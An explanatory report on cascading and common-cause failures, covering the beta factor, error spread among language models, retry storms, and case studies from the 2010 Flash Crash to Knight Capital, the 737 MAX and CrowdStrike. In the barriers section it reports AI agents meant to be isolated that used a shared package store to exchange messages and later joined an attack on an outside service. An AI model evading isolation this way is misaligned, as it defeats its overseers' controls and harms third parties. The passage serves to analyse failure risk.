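If ten independent systems each fail with probability 0.01, the probability that all ten fail together is 0.01<sup>10</sup>, or 10<sup>−20</sup>. Even a rare shared cause can make the true probability far higher. Safety engineers commonly model shared causes with the beta factor, which is the fraction of each component's failures that come from causes that bring down the whole group. K. N. Fleming introduced the beta factor, and according to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), it is still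 the default in standards such as IEC 61508.

With a beta of 0.1, a tenth of each system's failures have a shared cause, so the probability of a shared failure is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001. The remaining failures are independent and contribute about 0.009<sup>10</sup>, which is negligible. The probability that all ten systems fail together is therefore about 0.001, 10<sup>17</sup> times what it would be if all their failures were independent. The first backup reduces the probability of total failure from 0.01 to about 0.0011, and eight more reduce it only to 0.0010.

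*Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), on digital control systems in nuclear plants, separates the cause of a failure from the coupling factor that exposes several components to it. For the forty banks that shared one fraud score, the cause was a faulty update and the coupling factor was that all forty installed it overnight. Using different designs helps but never removes common-cause failures completely, according to *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014).

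The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause brings down either every system or none. If each pair among the ten systems instead had its own shared cause with a probability of 0.001, any two systems would fail together about as often as before, but all ten would fail together only about once in a trillion times. Researchers have measured how often pairs of AI models make the same mistakes, but pairwise figures alone are not enough to tell these two cases apart. The alpha-factor model assigns a separate probability to the failure of exactly two systems, exactly three and so on. Estimating these probabilities takes more data, and *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that engineers generally have very little information about common-cause failures.

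### What makes a failure stop or continue

A failure can limit itself even though nothing in it aims to stop. Four mechanisms do most of the work:

- Exhausted fuel: the failure runs out of parts it can affect. A faulty rule that cancels open orders stops when no open orders remain, although by then it has done all the damage it could.
- Negative feedback: the effects of the failure reduce its cause. If wrong answers drive users away from a chatbot, fewer people receive the next wrong answer.
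- Boundaries: the failure reaches a point where the links end, such as a program that accepts a different file format. In power grids, splitting the network into islands can have this effect.
- Repair that is faster than spread: parts recover before they can affect enough others.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) gives a formula for whether errors spread or die out among cooperating language models. It multiplies the rate at which errors pass along a link by a measure of how well connected the network is, then divides by the rate of recovery. If every component has five neighbours, the connectivity measure is 5. With a 10 per cent chance of passing an error along each link in each step and a 60 per cent chance of recovery, the result is about 0.83, and errors die out. If recovery falls to 40 per cent, the result is 1.25, and errors spread. A deployment can become unstable simply because the people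 who correct its errors have too much to do.

Copying is the simplest way for a failure to spread, because each copy can be copied again. *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (Russo, 2026) illustrates this with a billing program. One change to the code wrongly leaves out the last day of each billing period. When a test then fails, a second change makes it pass by leaving out the last day in its own code too. Undoing the first change no longer fixes the problem, because the second would still give March 30 days. If the second change had used the faulty code instead of copying its mistake, repairing the original would have fixed both.

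Positive feedback occurs when a failure strengthens its own cause, as when falling share prices triggered more automatic selling in 2010. Automatic retries are a common form in software. A program that gets no answer in time sends its request again, which adds to the load that delayed the answer. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated a server that could handle 35 requests per step and normally received 30. Clients repeated an unanswered request every four steps. The server recovered from a mild surge in demand, but after a larger one the backlog kept growing even when demand returned to 30, because the server was using its capacity on repeats of requests it had already answered.

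Neither part of this system was faulty on its own, and no attacker kept the failure going. The failure ended either when clients were made to wait longer after each attempt or when original requests were served before repeats. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a survey of 22 self-sustaining failures at 11 organisations. Retries were the most common sustaining effect and appeared in more than half of the incidents. Any pipeline that calls a language model and repeats the call after a timeout could have the same weakness.

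A faulty update installed on many machines at once can cause widespread failure without raising R, because many parts fail at the start. These initial failures can push other nodes over a threshold and leave too few people to carry out repairs. If updates are automatic, each restored machine may reinstall the fault.

### Barriers and failures without goals

A failure in a system without agents, such as a wrong credit score, spreads only along routes that already exist or that people open for it. It cannot create a new route when a barrier blocks one. Agents can, as in a July 2026 incident that Russo describes. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated used a shared store of software packages to exchange messages, and about 700 of them later took part in an attack on an outside service.

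Engineers can reasonably judge a barrier by its average performance when no agent is driving the failure and conditions stay similar. Against a capable agent, they have to consider the barrier's weakest point, because the agent may find it and use it repeatedly.

A failure can get past a barrier even when no agent is involved, often through sheer volume. A filter that stops 99.9 per cent of wrong outputs still lets through 1,000 in every million. The barrier may also fail for the same reason as the system it guards, as when one model checks another but both learned from the same faulty data. Designers sometimes overlook a route around the barrier, such as a backup system that copies corrupted records to the other side. People can also spread the failure by switching off a check that delays their work or typing a wrong figure into a separate system.

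A barrier can become part of the cascade. *SoK* describes how automated protection systems placed near one another could amplify a disturbance if each reacts to the others. The errors that get through a filter are also disproportionately those it cannot recognise, so a second filter of the same design will catch few of them.

### Limits of the models

The standard branching, threshold and interdependent-network models treat the links between parts as fixed and leave out how people adapt. Staff may lower R, the average number of further failures each failure causes, by disconnecting a faulty service or telephoning a customer instead of trusting the screen. They may also raise it, for example if they receive so many complaints that they approve cases without reading them. The models give every failure the same weight, so a misfiled advertisement and a fatal dose of medicine each add one to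 the total.

The parameters of these models are rarely known for AI systems. Russo reconstructed links among 33,105 code changes that AI agents wrote in 2,731 repositories, counting two changes as linked if they were open at the same time and modified the same file. In thirteen repositories, which held 42.5 per cent of the changes, the model predicts that a fault would keep spreading if it crossed just one link in twenty. The true rate is unknown, and could be much lower, because Russo's records show only where a fault could cross.

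*From Spark to Fire* fitted rates of spread and recovery to errors among language models. Fitting one of its two formulas often pushed the spread rate to its maximum and the recovery rate to zero, so the estimates depend heavily on the choice of formula. Laboratory figures also may not apply to real deployments. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026), which tested a multi-stage language-model pipeline, cautions that its cascade rate describes only its own experimental sequences.

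Dobson and Carreras could measure R for power lines because one utility had logged the time of every outage on its network. An AI supply chain usually runs through several companies, and *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) points out that none of them has complete knowledge or control of it. The company that supplies a model may never learn that a customer's customer acted on a wrong output.

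## Market flash crashes reconstructed from trading records

Exchanges log the time, price and size of every trade, so investigators can follow a market crash almost second by second. The most studied case is the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when US share prices fell sharply and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. An execution algorithm with one fixed rule for selling played a central role.

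The main official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading. *The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes its narrative at length and adds a statistical analysis. The two accounts are not fully independent, because the regulators based part of their narrative on an early version of that analysis.

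### Thirteen minutes down, twenty-three minutes up

Traders were nervous well before the crash. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Bart Chilton (2010) blamed worsening economic news from Europe and noted that by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers.

At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The group was selling them to protect shares it already owned against a fall in price. The program's target was to sell 9 per cent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* notes that the group could have sold the contracts as one block or managed the order itself.

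At first, other traders bought the contracts being sold. Some were high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds and try to hold very little at any time. Others were investors who wanted the contracts, or arbitrageurs, who profit when the same thing has two prices. The arbitrageurs bought the falling E-mini and sold either the individual shares in the index or SPY, a fund that tracks it. This passed the selling pressure on to the share market.

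After about nine minutes, the high-frequency traders began selling the contracts they had bought, according to WatersTechnology. By 2:45:28 p.m. the fund group's program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the price of the E-mini had fallen by 5.1 per cent since 2:32. Buyers' standing orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of their level at the start of the day.

At that moment the Stop Logic system at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-mini trades, paused the market for five seconds. The system does this when a chain of automatic orders would otherwise push the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points, or roughly half a per cent. During a pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but nobody can trade. The exchange then reopens the market with an auction that sets a single starting price. When trading resumed at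 2:45:33 the price steadied, and over the next 23 minutes it rose by 6.4 per cent, almost to where it had started.

Many individual shares were still falling. Small investors had left stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell once a price drops to a chosen level, and these orders now reached a market with few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that some were at a penny or $100,000. Market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell, had to quote prices continuously, and some did so with "stub quotes" so far from the market price that they never expected anyone to accept them. Once the better offers were gone, incoming orders matched with the stub quotes.

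These trades accounted for a small fraction of the roughly two billion shares, worth $56 billion, that changed hands in those 20 minutes. More than 98 per cent of the shares traded within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price.

### How volume drove the selling

The program's rule of taking only 9 per cent of the volume should keep a seller from overwhelming the market only if high volume means many willing buyers. But on May 6 a large part of the volume came from intermediaries selling the same contracts to one another.

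Kirilenko and colleagues call this the "hot potato" effect in a 2014 version of their paper. In the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27 p.m., high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of total volume, but their combined holdings changed by only about 200, so almost none of that trading took contracts off the market. Under the 9 per cent rule, however, trading 27,000 contracts would let the program sell about 2,400 more in the following minute.

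The loop has the same form as the branching model. Suppose each contract the program sells produces m contracts of trading volume within the minute, counting the original sale and all the resales. The program will sell 9 per cent of that volume in the next minute, so each contract sold causes 0.09 × m further sales, which is the model's R. R is 0.45 if each contract changes hands five times, 0.99 if it changes hands eleven times, and 1.08 if it changes hands twelve times. When R is above 1, the selling would speed up every minute until the order ran out or something else intervened.

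A lower R still affects the pace of selling. If unrelated trading amounts to 10,000 contracts a minute and nobody resells what the program sells, the program settles at about 990 contracts a minute. If each contract changes hands five times, it settles at about 1,640, and at ten times it reaches 9,000. The same instruction can therefore produce much faster selling on some days than on others.

The program sold much faster than it would have on an ordinary day. E-mini volume over the three previous days averaged about 5,900 contracts a minute. At 9 per cent of that, the full order would have taken about two hours and twenty minutes, but according to the regulators it took about twenty. The loop doesn't explain all of the difference, because worried investors were already trading heavily.

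It is hard to tell from volume figures how much of this came from the loop. A program that always sells 9 per cent of the volume will have the same share whether it is causing the rest of the trading or only keeping pace with it. The program's known rule and the burst of trading among intermediaries are together enough to establish that the loop existed, but they don't give a value for m.

A program that sold 1,000 contracts a minute regardless of volume would have broken the loop, because its R would have been zero. A program with a minimum price would also have broken it, because it would have stopped selling once the market fell below that price. The official report's lessons section, reprinted in *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), warns that high volume is not a reliable sign that a market can absorb a large order.

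### What the account records show

Kirilenko and colleagues used confidential records of every E-mini trade from May 3 to May 6, which identified the accounts on both sides. From more than 15,000 accounts, they picked out intermediaries, defined as accounts that traded regularly but held small positions relative to their trading volume, both during the day and at the end of it. They classified the 16 most active intermediaries as High Frequency Traders and the rest, nearly 200, as Market Makers. They based these labels only on the first three days, so an account that behaved differently during the crash kept its label.

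Intermediaries usually supply a market's slack by holding contracts until a buyer arrives. Over the four days, the two groups of intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts net, less than a tenth of the 75,000 that the program had to sell. As prices fell on May 6, traders who were reducing their positions that day sold about 34,000 more contracts than traders who were building positions bought. A group that Kirilenko and colleagues call Opportunistic Traders, which included arbitrageurs, bought most of the excess.

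Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether intermediaries had changed their behaviour by comparing second-by-second changes in the intermediaries' holdings with price changes in the same second and the previous 20 seconds. While prices fell, the relationship was statistically much the same as on the calm days for High Frequency Traders, but it changed significantly for Market Makers. Official investigators also found that fewer Market Makers were active during parts of the crash.

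The fast traders did some harm. They bought about 3,000 contracts early in the fall and sold about 2,000 of them shortly before the pause, as prices dropped further. They were getting rid of holdings within minutes, as they did every day, but this time there were hardly any buyers outside their own group. The 2014 version makes the point more strongly than the published one, concluding that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts available at each price ahead of slower traders. Leveson's remark about accidents in which nothing failed fits these traders well, since an inspection of their programs on May 5 would have found the same behaviour as on May 6.

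Kirilenko and colleagues acknowledge that independent researchers will probably never validate these results, because the source data are confidential. The records also cover only trades, so they omit canceled orders.

That omission matters for the dispute over Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader whom US authorities charged in 2015. He had used spoofing, placing large orders he intended to cancel to give a false impression of supply or demand. He pleaded guilty in 2016, and the CFTC alleged that his sell orders had contributed to the imbalance on May 6. Sceptics reply that he used the same technique on many days without a crash, and that he had switched off his program minutes before the price reached its low. Both sides may be partly right, since false sell orders could have discouraged buyers earlier in the afternoon without setting off the final fall. Trade records cannot settle the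 question, because a successful spoof order is cancelled before it trades.

Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen studied the large seller's own trading and emphasised a different weakness, the arbitrage between the E-mini and the SPY fund. According to Kirilenko and colleagues' summary of their work, this arbitrage may have broken down during the crash and the recovery. Normally, if the E-mini becomes cheaper than SPY, arbitrageurs buy E-minis and sell SPY until the gap closes. When they stop, anyone selling E-minis can reach only the buyers in the E-mini market, even if many people want to buy the same shares elsewhere.

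The coupling between the two markets spread the selling from futures to shares, but it also gave the futures market access to many more buyers, which is a form of slack. Cutting the link would have protected shares from the futures market and probably made the fall in futures worse.

Menkveld and Yueshen also found that half of the program's sell orders were limit orders, which set a minimum price, and half were market orders, which accept the best price available. The data firm Nanex had argued that the seller never submitted orders that could execute immediately. If that were true, the program would have sold only when buyers accepted its price, and other traders would bear more of the blame for driving the price down.

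### What limited the damage

The program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, more than half its order, when the price reached its low. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* describes a firm, evidently the same one, that sold and did not buy between 2:32 and 2:51 p.m. The price therefore recovered while the original source of selling pressure was still active, which rules out the simplest explanation for the end of the fall, that the program had run out of contracts.

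The timing of the five-second pause is the best evidence that it caused the rebound. The SEC and CFTC (2010) stated in slides for a meeting that May that the rebound began with the pause, and in their final report they judged that a pause can give people time to reconsider and algorithms time to reset. The pause could plausibly have started the rebound because it interrupted the hot-potato trading, and the reopening auction let buyers commit at the same moment instead of each waiting for someone else to go first. Individual shares had no such pause, and many fell further after 2:45.

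The comparison with shares is only suggestive, because shares differed from the E-mini in other ways. Trading in each share was split among several venues, and small investors' stop-loss orders added to the selling. The exchange also pauses trading only after an extreme move, which is often close to its end anyway. Still, the pause probably did help, because prices changed direction within seconds of it.

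Prices rose despite heavier selling because low prices had attracted buyers. In the 23 minutes of recovery, traders who were reducing their positions sold about 110,000 contracts net, compared with about 84,000 during the fall. Traders building up positions bought about 110,000 contracts net, more than twice as many as before the pause. This is negative feedback, since each drop in price made buying more attractive. It took time to work because many investors do not watch the market by the second, and a person who sees an unexplained 5 per cent fall will want to check for news.

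The five-second pause helped stop the fall partly by giving buyers time to act. It was long enough for a trader at a screen, or a program with a volatility rule, to enter an order. If buyers had not wanted the contracts at that price, the market would have kept falling when it reopened.

Buyers wanted the contracts because the companies in the index had not lost much value in 13 minutes, so the lower price was a bargain for anyone who trusted the earlier one. The companies' stable value was probably necessary for such a complete recovery, but it could not stop the fall by itself, because the companies were just as sound at 2:44 p.m., when prices were still falling. This protection is also missing when a mistaken automatic sale coincides with real bad news, since buyers then cannot tell how much of the fall is a mistake.

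Exchanges and the industry's self-regulator cancelled trades made at prices more than 60 per cent away from a reference price. This protected people who had traded at the most extreme prices, but it came too late to affect the fall and left many losses in place. For example, if a share with a reference price of $50 had sold for $21, the sale stood because the price was only 58 per cent lower.

The prospect of cancellation may even have discouraged buyers on the day. Suppose a trader buys a share at a very low price and quickly sells it for more. If the exchange later cancels only the purchase, the trader has sold a share he never owned and may have to buy it back at a loss. Many traders told the regulators that uncertainty over which trades would stand affected their willingness to trade, and the regulators later adopted clearer rules. Cancelling trades is a safeguard that repairs some of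 the harm to individuals but may make it harder for the market to recover.

The crash reached its low about 75 minutes before the stock market closed. Funds and lenders use closing prices to value portfolios and decide whether borrowers must put up more money. A crash at 3:59 would have left them with distorted prices overnight, and some borrowers might have had to sell the next morning. The timing was luck, like the wind direction after a chemical leak. The market recovered only partly by the close. The Dow Jones index, which had dropped by nearly 1,000 points, closed down 348, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

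The share-trading figures allow a rough estimate of the financial harm. If every share sold between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. had gone for 10 per cent less than its 2:40 price, sellers would have lost about $6 billion. The true figure is probably lower, because only a small minority of trades were at extreme prices and many others were close to normal. Most of the harm was a transfer between investors, since buyers gained what sellers lost. Some people sold their savings for a fraction of their value, but even a $6 billion loss is more than a thousand times smaller than Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold of $10 trillion.

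### US Treasuries in October 2014

A flash event in US government bonds on October 15, 2014 shows that a market can reverse direction without a pause. This is the world's deepest government bond market, and it was worth $12.7 trillion at the time, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Just Released* (2015). Staff of five US authorities reconstructed the day's events in *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015).

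Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. on October 15, the yield on the ten-year bond, which falls when the bond's price rises, dropped by 0.16 percentage points and then rebounded. Its range for the whole day was 0.37 points. The range had been wider on only three days since 1998, and all three had major policy announcements. The only notable news on October 15 was a slightly disappointing report on retail sales, released an hour before the sharpest move.

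The investigators found no equivalent of the 2010 sell program. None of the several large trades that morning was unusual in size, and the data did not suggest that any directly caused the 12-minute swing. The number of standing orders had already dropped steeply in the hour before it. During the swing, banks quoted worse prices and for a time offered few or no bonds for sale, while high-speed trading firms kept their prices close to the market but for smaller amounts. By protecting themselves in these ways, the two groups together left the market thin.

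As in 2010, trading was very heavy, but the participants' overall positions barely changed. The investigators also found that firms traded with themselves more often than usual, though they could not say whether this had contributed.

The electronic venues for the bonds themselves had no circuit breakers. The futures exchange did, but trading continued without interruption, and the price returned to roughly its earlier level within minutes. However, the swing was much smaller than the 2010 crash, and the order book never came as close to empty, so this recovery does not show that the E-mini would also have recovered without a forced pause.

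### Sterling in October 2016

Trading pauses failed to stop sterling from losing about 9 per cent against the dollar within a minute on October 7, 2016, shortly after midnight in London. *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, gives the sequence of events in British time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
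| 00:07:03 | Sterling stands at $1.26 and begins to fall under heavy selling |
| 00:07:15 | The CME pauses sterling futures for ten seconds; on the main currency platform, the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices widens sharply |
| 00:07:29 | Futures reach the lowest price the exchange allows that day |
| 00:07:34 | Sterling reaches $1.20, and several currency platforms have no buy orders left |
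| 00:07:41 | Sterling trades at $1.1491 on the main platform |
| 00:09:29 | The CME halts futures for two minutes |
| 00:11:57 | The CME pauses futures for ten seconds again |
| 00:20 | Prices settle about 2.2 per cent below their level before the fall |

The first pause stopped only futures trading, while most sterling trading takes place elsewhere and continued. Some automated market makers set their prices using the CME price, which they lost during the halts. The pause could therefore have removed buyers from the market that was still open. But prices had already been plunging for several seconds, which would also have driven buyers away. BIS concludes that the two effects cannot be separated, although it thinks the long halts may have made the crash worse. It suggests that halts may have had the same effect on share trading on August 24, 2015, when only some venues halted.

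The selling had different causes than in 2010. Many dealers had sold currency options, contracts whose risk changes with the exchange rate. As sterling fell, they needed to sell sterling to keep their risk at the same level, and some did this automatically, regardless of how many buyers there were. Customers' stop-loss orders added to the pressure. Supervisory data from 12 large dealers suggest that a fall to the night's lowest prices could have required sales of up to about £3.5 billion. Trading on the two main platforms totalled just over £2 billion in the ten minutes around the event.

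According to the same data, a further fall would have required dealers and customers to sell little more. Sterling may therefore have stopped falling and recovered partly because this automatic selling had run out. The E-mini, by contrast, had recovered while its seller was still active. However, the BIS figures show what dealers and customers might have needed to sell, not what they sold.

Few people could judge the fall calmly at that hour. Some banks had left sterling to staff with less experience of the currency and lower risk limits. Some firms' programs stopped quoting prices for up to half an hour, and many needed a manager's permission to restart. An automatic shutdown that only a person can reverse protects the firm, but at midnight it can keep a buyer out of the market long after the danger has passed.

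Cancelling trades was messier than in 2010 because currency trading has no single exchange that can declare a trade invalid. Some pairs of traders agreed to cancel or reprice their deals, and others did not. The payout on some contracts depended on the lowest price reached, but dealers hesitated to agree on that price because they feared that discussing it would break competition rules.

No systemically important institution suffered a material loss, and the fall hardly spread to other markets. Several firms told the BIS that they had adjusted their risk limits after a sharp move in the Swiss franc in January 2015. Those changes may have protected the firms but also made them quicker to withdraw from the market, a tension Min and Borch describe in their work on automated trading.

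### Citigroup's mistaken basket in May 2022

The time a program takes to do its work is another kind of slack, as in the case of a mistaken order at Citigroup in London. On May 2, 2022, a trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but entered one worth $444 billion. According to 2024 notices from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of the basket, and the other $189 billion went to an execution algorithm. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order.

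The controls prevented most of the potential harm, but they let through an order more than 3,000 times the intended size. No control rejected the whole basket, and the trader was able to dismiss a list of warnings without reading all of it. The remaining protection came from the algorithm's schedule, which was designed to spread sales over the rest of the day, so the algorithm had sold less than 1 per cent of the order it received when the trader intervened. The 2010 program had no schedule, and faster trading in the market left less time for anyone to stop it.

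Prices in several European markets dropped sharply and then recovered. As in 2010, nothing had happened to the companies to justify the drop. But this time a person also removed the source of the selling, so the recovery is weaker evidence that buyers alone would have been enough to restore prices. The two authorities fined the bank a total of about £61.6 million.

### The crash that did not happen

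The 2010 trading records up to the pause at 2:45:28 p.m. fit two accounts of what the pause prevented. In one, the program's remaining 40,000 contracts would have hit an almost empty order book. The fast traders would have kept reselling them to one another, and the resulting volume would have made the program sell even faster. Falling futures prices would have pulled more shares down to their stop-loss prices. In the other account, buyers were already preparing to act, and the price would have started to rise a few seconds later, perhaps after falling a few per cent further.

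More detailed records would only partly fill this gap. A log of all orders would show who placed bids during the five-second pause, but those traders knew that trading had stopped and would resume with an auction. No record could show what they would have done if trading had continued. The Treasury and sterling events are imperfect comparisons because the markets, sellers and times of day were different.

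The record also contains only a few events, and in all of them prices recovered most of their losses. BIS considers the possibility that a flash event does not correct itself and leaves a market at a price unrelated to its fundamentals. It expects that such an event, or more frequent disruption, could weaken confidence enough to affect the wider economy. Traders might then charge more for their services, and companies might stop hedging against currency movements for fear that a momentary price would trigger their contracts.

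## Investigations of automation and software failures

Investigators can establish from trading records what a program did to a market, but they usually need a company's code, e-mails and maintenance logs to find out why. Detailed accounts of this kind exist for accidents involving the stockbroker Knight Capital in 2012, Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 and the network company Cloudflare in 2025. Public authorities investigated Knight and Boeing, while CrowdStrike and Cloudflare wrote their own reports and had an interest in reassuring their customers.

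### Knight Capital's revived code

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in SMARS, a program that sent orders to stock exchanges. SMARS split each "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and should have stopped sending them once they had filled the parent. The main account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

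The fault developed over nine years. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg used a counter to detect when an order was complete, and in 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. In July 2012 the firm wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors, and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

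When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which had no working counter and kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's software detected that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this to SMARS.

Knight could have caught the problem before the market opened. Its systems sent staff 97 e-mails, starting at about 8:01 a.m., that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After 9:30 senior employees saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced the limit. The monitoring screen did not display limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

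Staff tried to repair SMARS while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, so flagged orders started Power Peg on those servers too. This made the failure worse because the old version was the defective one. Staff did not know that, and undoing the latest change is a sensible response to most software faults.

Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes. By then, 212 small customer orders had produced 4 million trades, and Knight held positions of about $6.65 billion, counting shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning. At that average rate, the account would have passed its $2 million limit in about a second. Unlike the 2010 futures program, which had a fixed quantity to sell, Power Peg would have continued until someone intervened or the firm could no longer trade.

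The loss almost bankrupted Knight, according to Finance Magnates (2013), and the firm's parent merged with a competitor the following year. Other investors received better or worse prices than they otherwise would have. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. But the SEC describes no failure at another firm. Nobody else was running Power Peg, and Knight's buying and selling were nearly equal in value, which probably limited the effect on the market as a whole. Other traders also gained much of what Knight lost.

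### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it aerodynamically unstable in some critical situations, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down when it appeared too high. MCAS followed a fixed rule and relied on a single sensor to measure the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight.

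Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. According to a summary of *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, the aircraft had similar problems on its previous flight, after mechanics had installed a faulty sensor. The crew landed but reported the defect incompletely, and nobody fixed it.

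The next crew had little to help them understand what was happening. According to AIN's (2019) report on the investigation, Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manuals and training, and an alert meant to warn of disagreement between the aircraft's sensors was missing. Boeing had also assumed, in line with US regulatory guidance, that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the investigators' conclusion that this assumption proved wrong when MCAS activated repeatedly.

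The repeated activations removed much of the pilots' slack. They could counter one push, but MCAS could then reset and push again. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later approved changes to the aircraft, its return-to-service summary listed the reliance on one sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated activation as the second (FAA, 2022).

About 350 aircraft of the type were registered before the crashes, according to DW, and they kept flying for another 132 days after the first one. The FAA issued an emergency directive, and Boeing sent airlines a message about MCAS. In a risk analysis, the FAA estimated that the flaw could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected it. Because the fleet would fly for several decades, that average implied only a small chance of a crash in the few months Boeing needed to prepare a fix. It is impossible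 to tell from a single event whether the estimate was much too low or the next crash was exceptionally bad luck.

On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346, not counting a rescue diver who died after the first. Regulators then grounded the fleet worldwide, for 20 months by Flightradar24's count. Indonesia's final report on the first crash came out in October 2019, more than seven months after the second, so airlines and regulators had to decide without it whether to keep the aircraft flying.

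An individual MAX was tightly coupled, since a bad reading could put it into a dive within minutes, but the fleet was loosely coupled. A crash in Indonesia did not affect aircraft of the same design in Ethiopia, so regulators had four months to prevent the second accident. That time could save lives only if someone acted on the first crash, and regulators did not ground the aircraft before the second.

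Investigators disagree about the pilots' role. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) names repeated, uncommanded MCAS activation as the most probable cause. According to Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*, all ten contributing factors in the report also concern MCAS and Boeing. The US National Transportation Safety Board objected that the report paid too little attention to human performance (NTSB, 2023). Both positions could be right. Better preparation might have saved the flight, although the pilots needed it only because of a flaw in the aircraft.

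*Unsafe at any AUC* reports that Boeing cited the record of a similar system on a military tanker as evidence of safety, although the version on the 737 MAX differed in important ways. According to the House committee, both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with regulations. The committee concluded from two fatal crashes of a compliant aircraft that the regulatory system needed repair.

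### CrowdStrike's content file

CrowdStrike sells software that monitors computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where an unhandled error can crash the whole machine. The company frequently sends out content files that specify what behaviour the software should look for, without changing the software itself. On July 19, 2024, one of these files crashed an estimated 8.5 million Windows devices (Microsoft, *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage*, 2024).

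CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between a definitions file, which listed 21 inputs for a new kind of detection, and the software, which supplied only 20. The company's tests and first four releases of this content did not expose the mismatch because they accepted any value for the last input, so the software never had to read it. When the July file required a specific value, the software tried to read a 21st input that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

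A validation program had approved the content file, but it checked new content against the definitions file and so also expected 21 inputs. It could catch content that contradicted the definitions, but not a mistake in the definitions themselves. The successful releases in March and April were also weak evidence of safety, because none of them used the input that later caused the crash.

CrowdStrike released new versions of its software in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It released content files without stages, and customers had little control over when they arrived. According to the company's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. The file did not affect Macs or Linux computers, or Windows machines that were offline for those 78 minutes.

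Withdrawing the file did not repair computers that had already crashed. If a computer restarted and stayed on long enough, it could download the corrected file. Otherwise someone had to delete the faulty one. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* explains that staff had to do this on each computer unless their organisation could automate it, and that encrypted machines could also require a recovery key. Getting about 99 per cent of the usual number of machines back online took until July 29, about 200 times as long as the faulty file had been available.

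The CrowdStrike outage was a common-cause failure. The crashed computers did not infect one another, so R between machines was close to zero, yet the damage was worldwide. By Microsoft's count, the outage affected less than 1 per cent of all Windows devices, but these belonged disproportionately to large organisations running critical services. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reports disruption at airlines, healthcare providers and government agencies. A supplier's share of all computers can therefore be a poor measure of how much depends on it.

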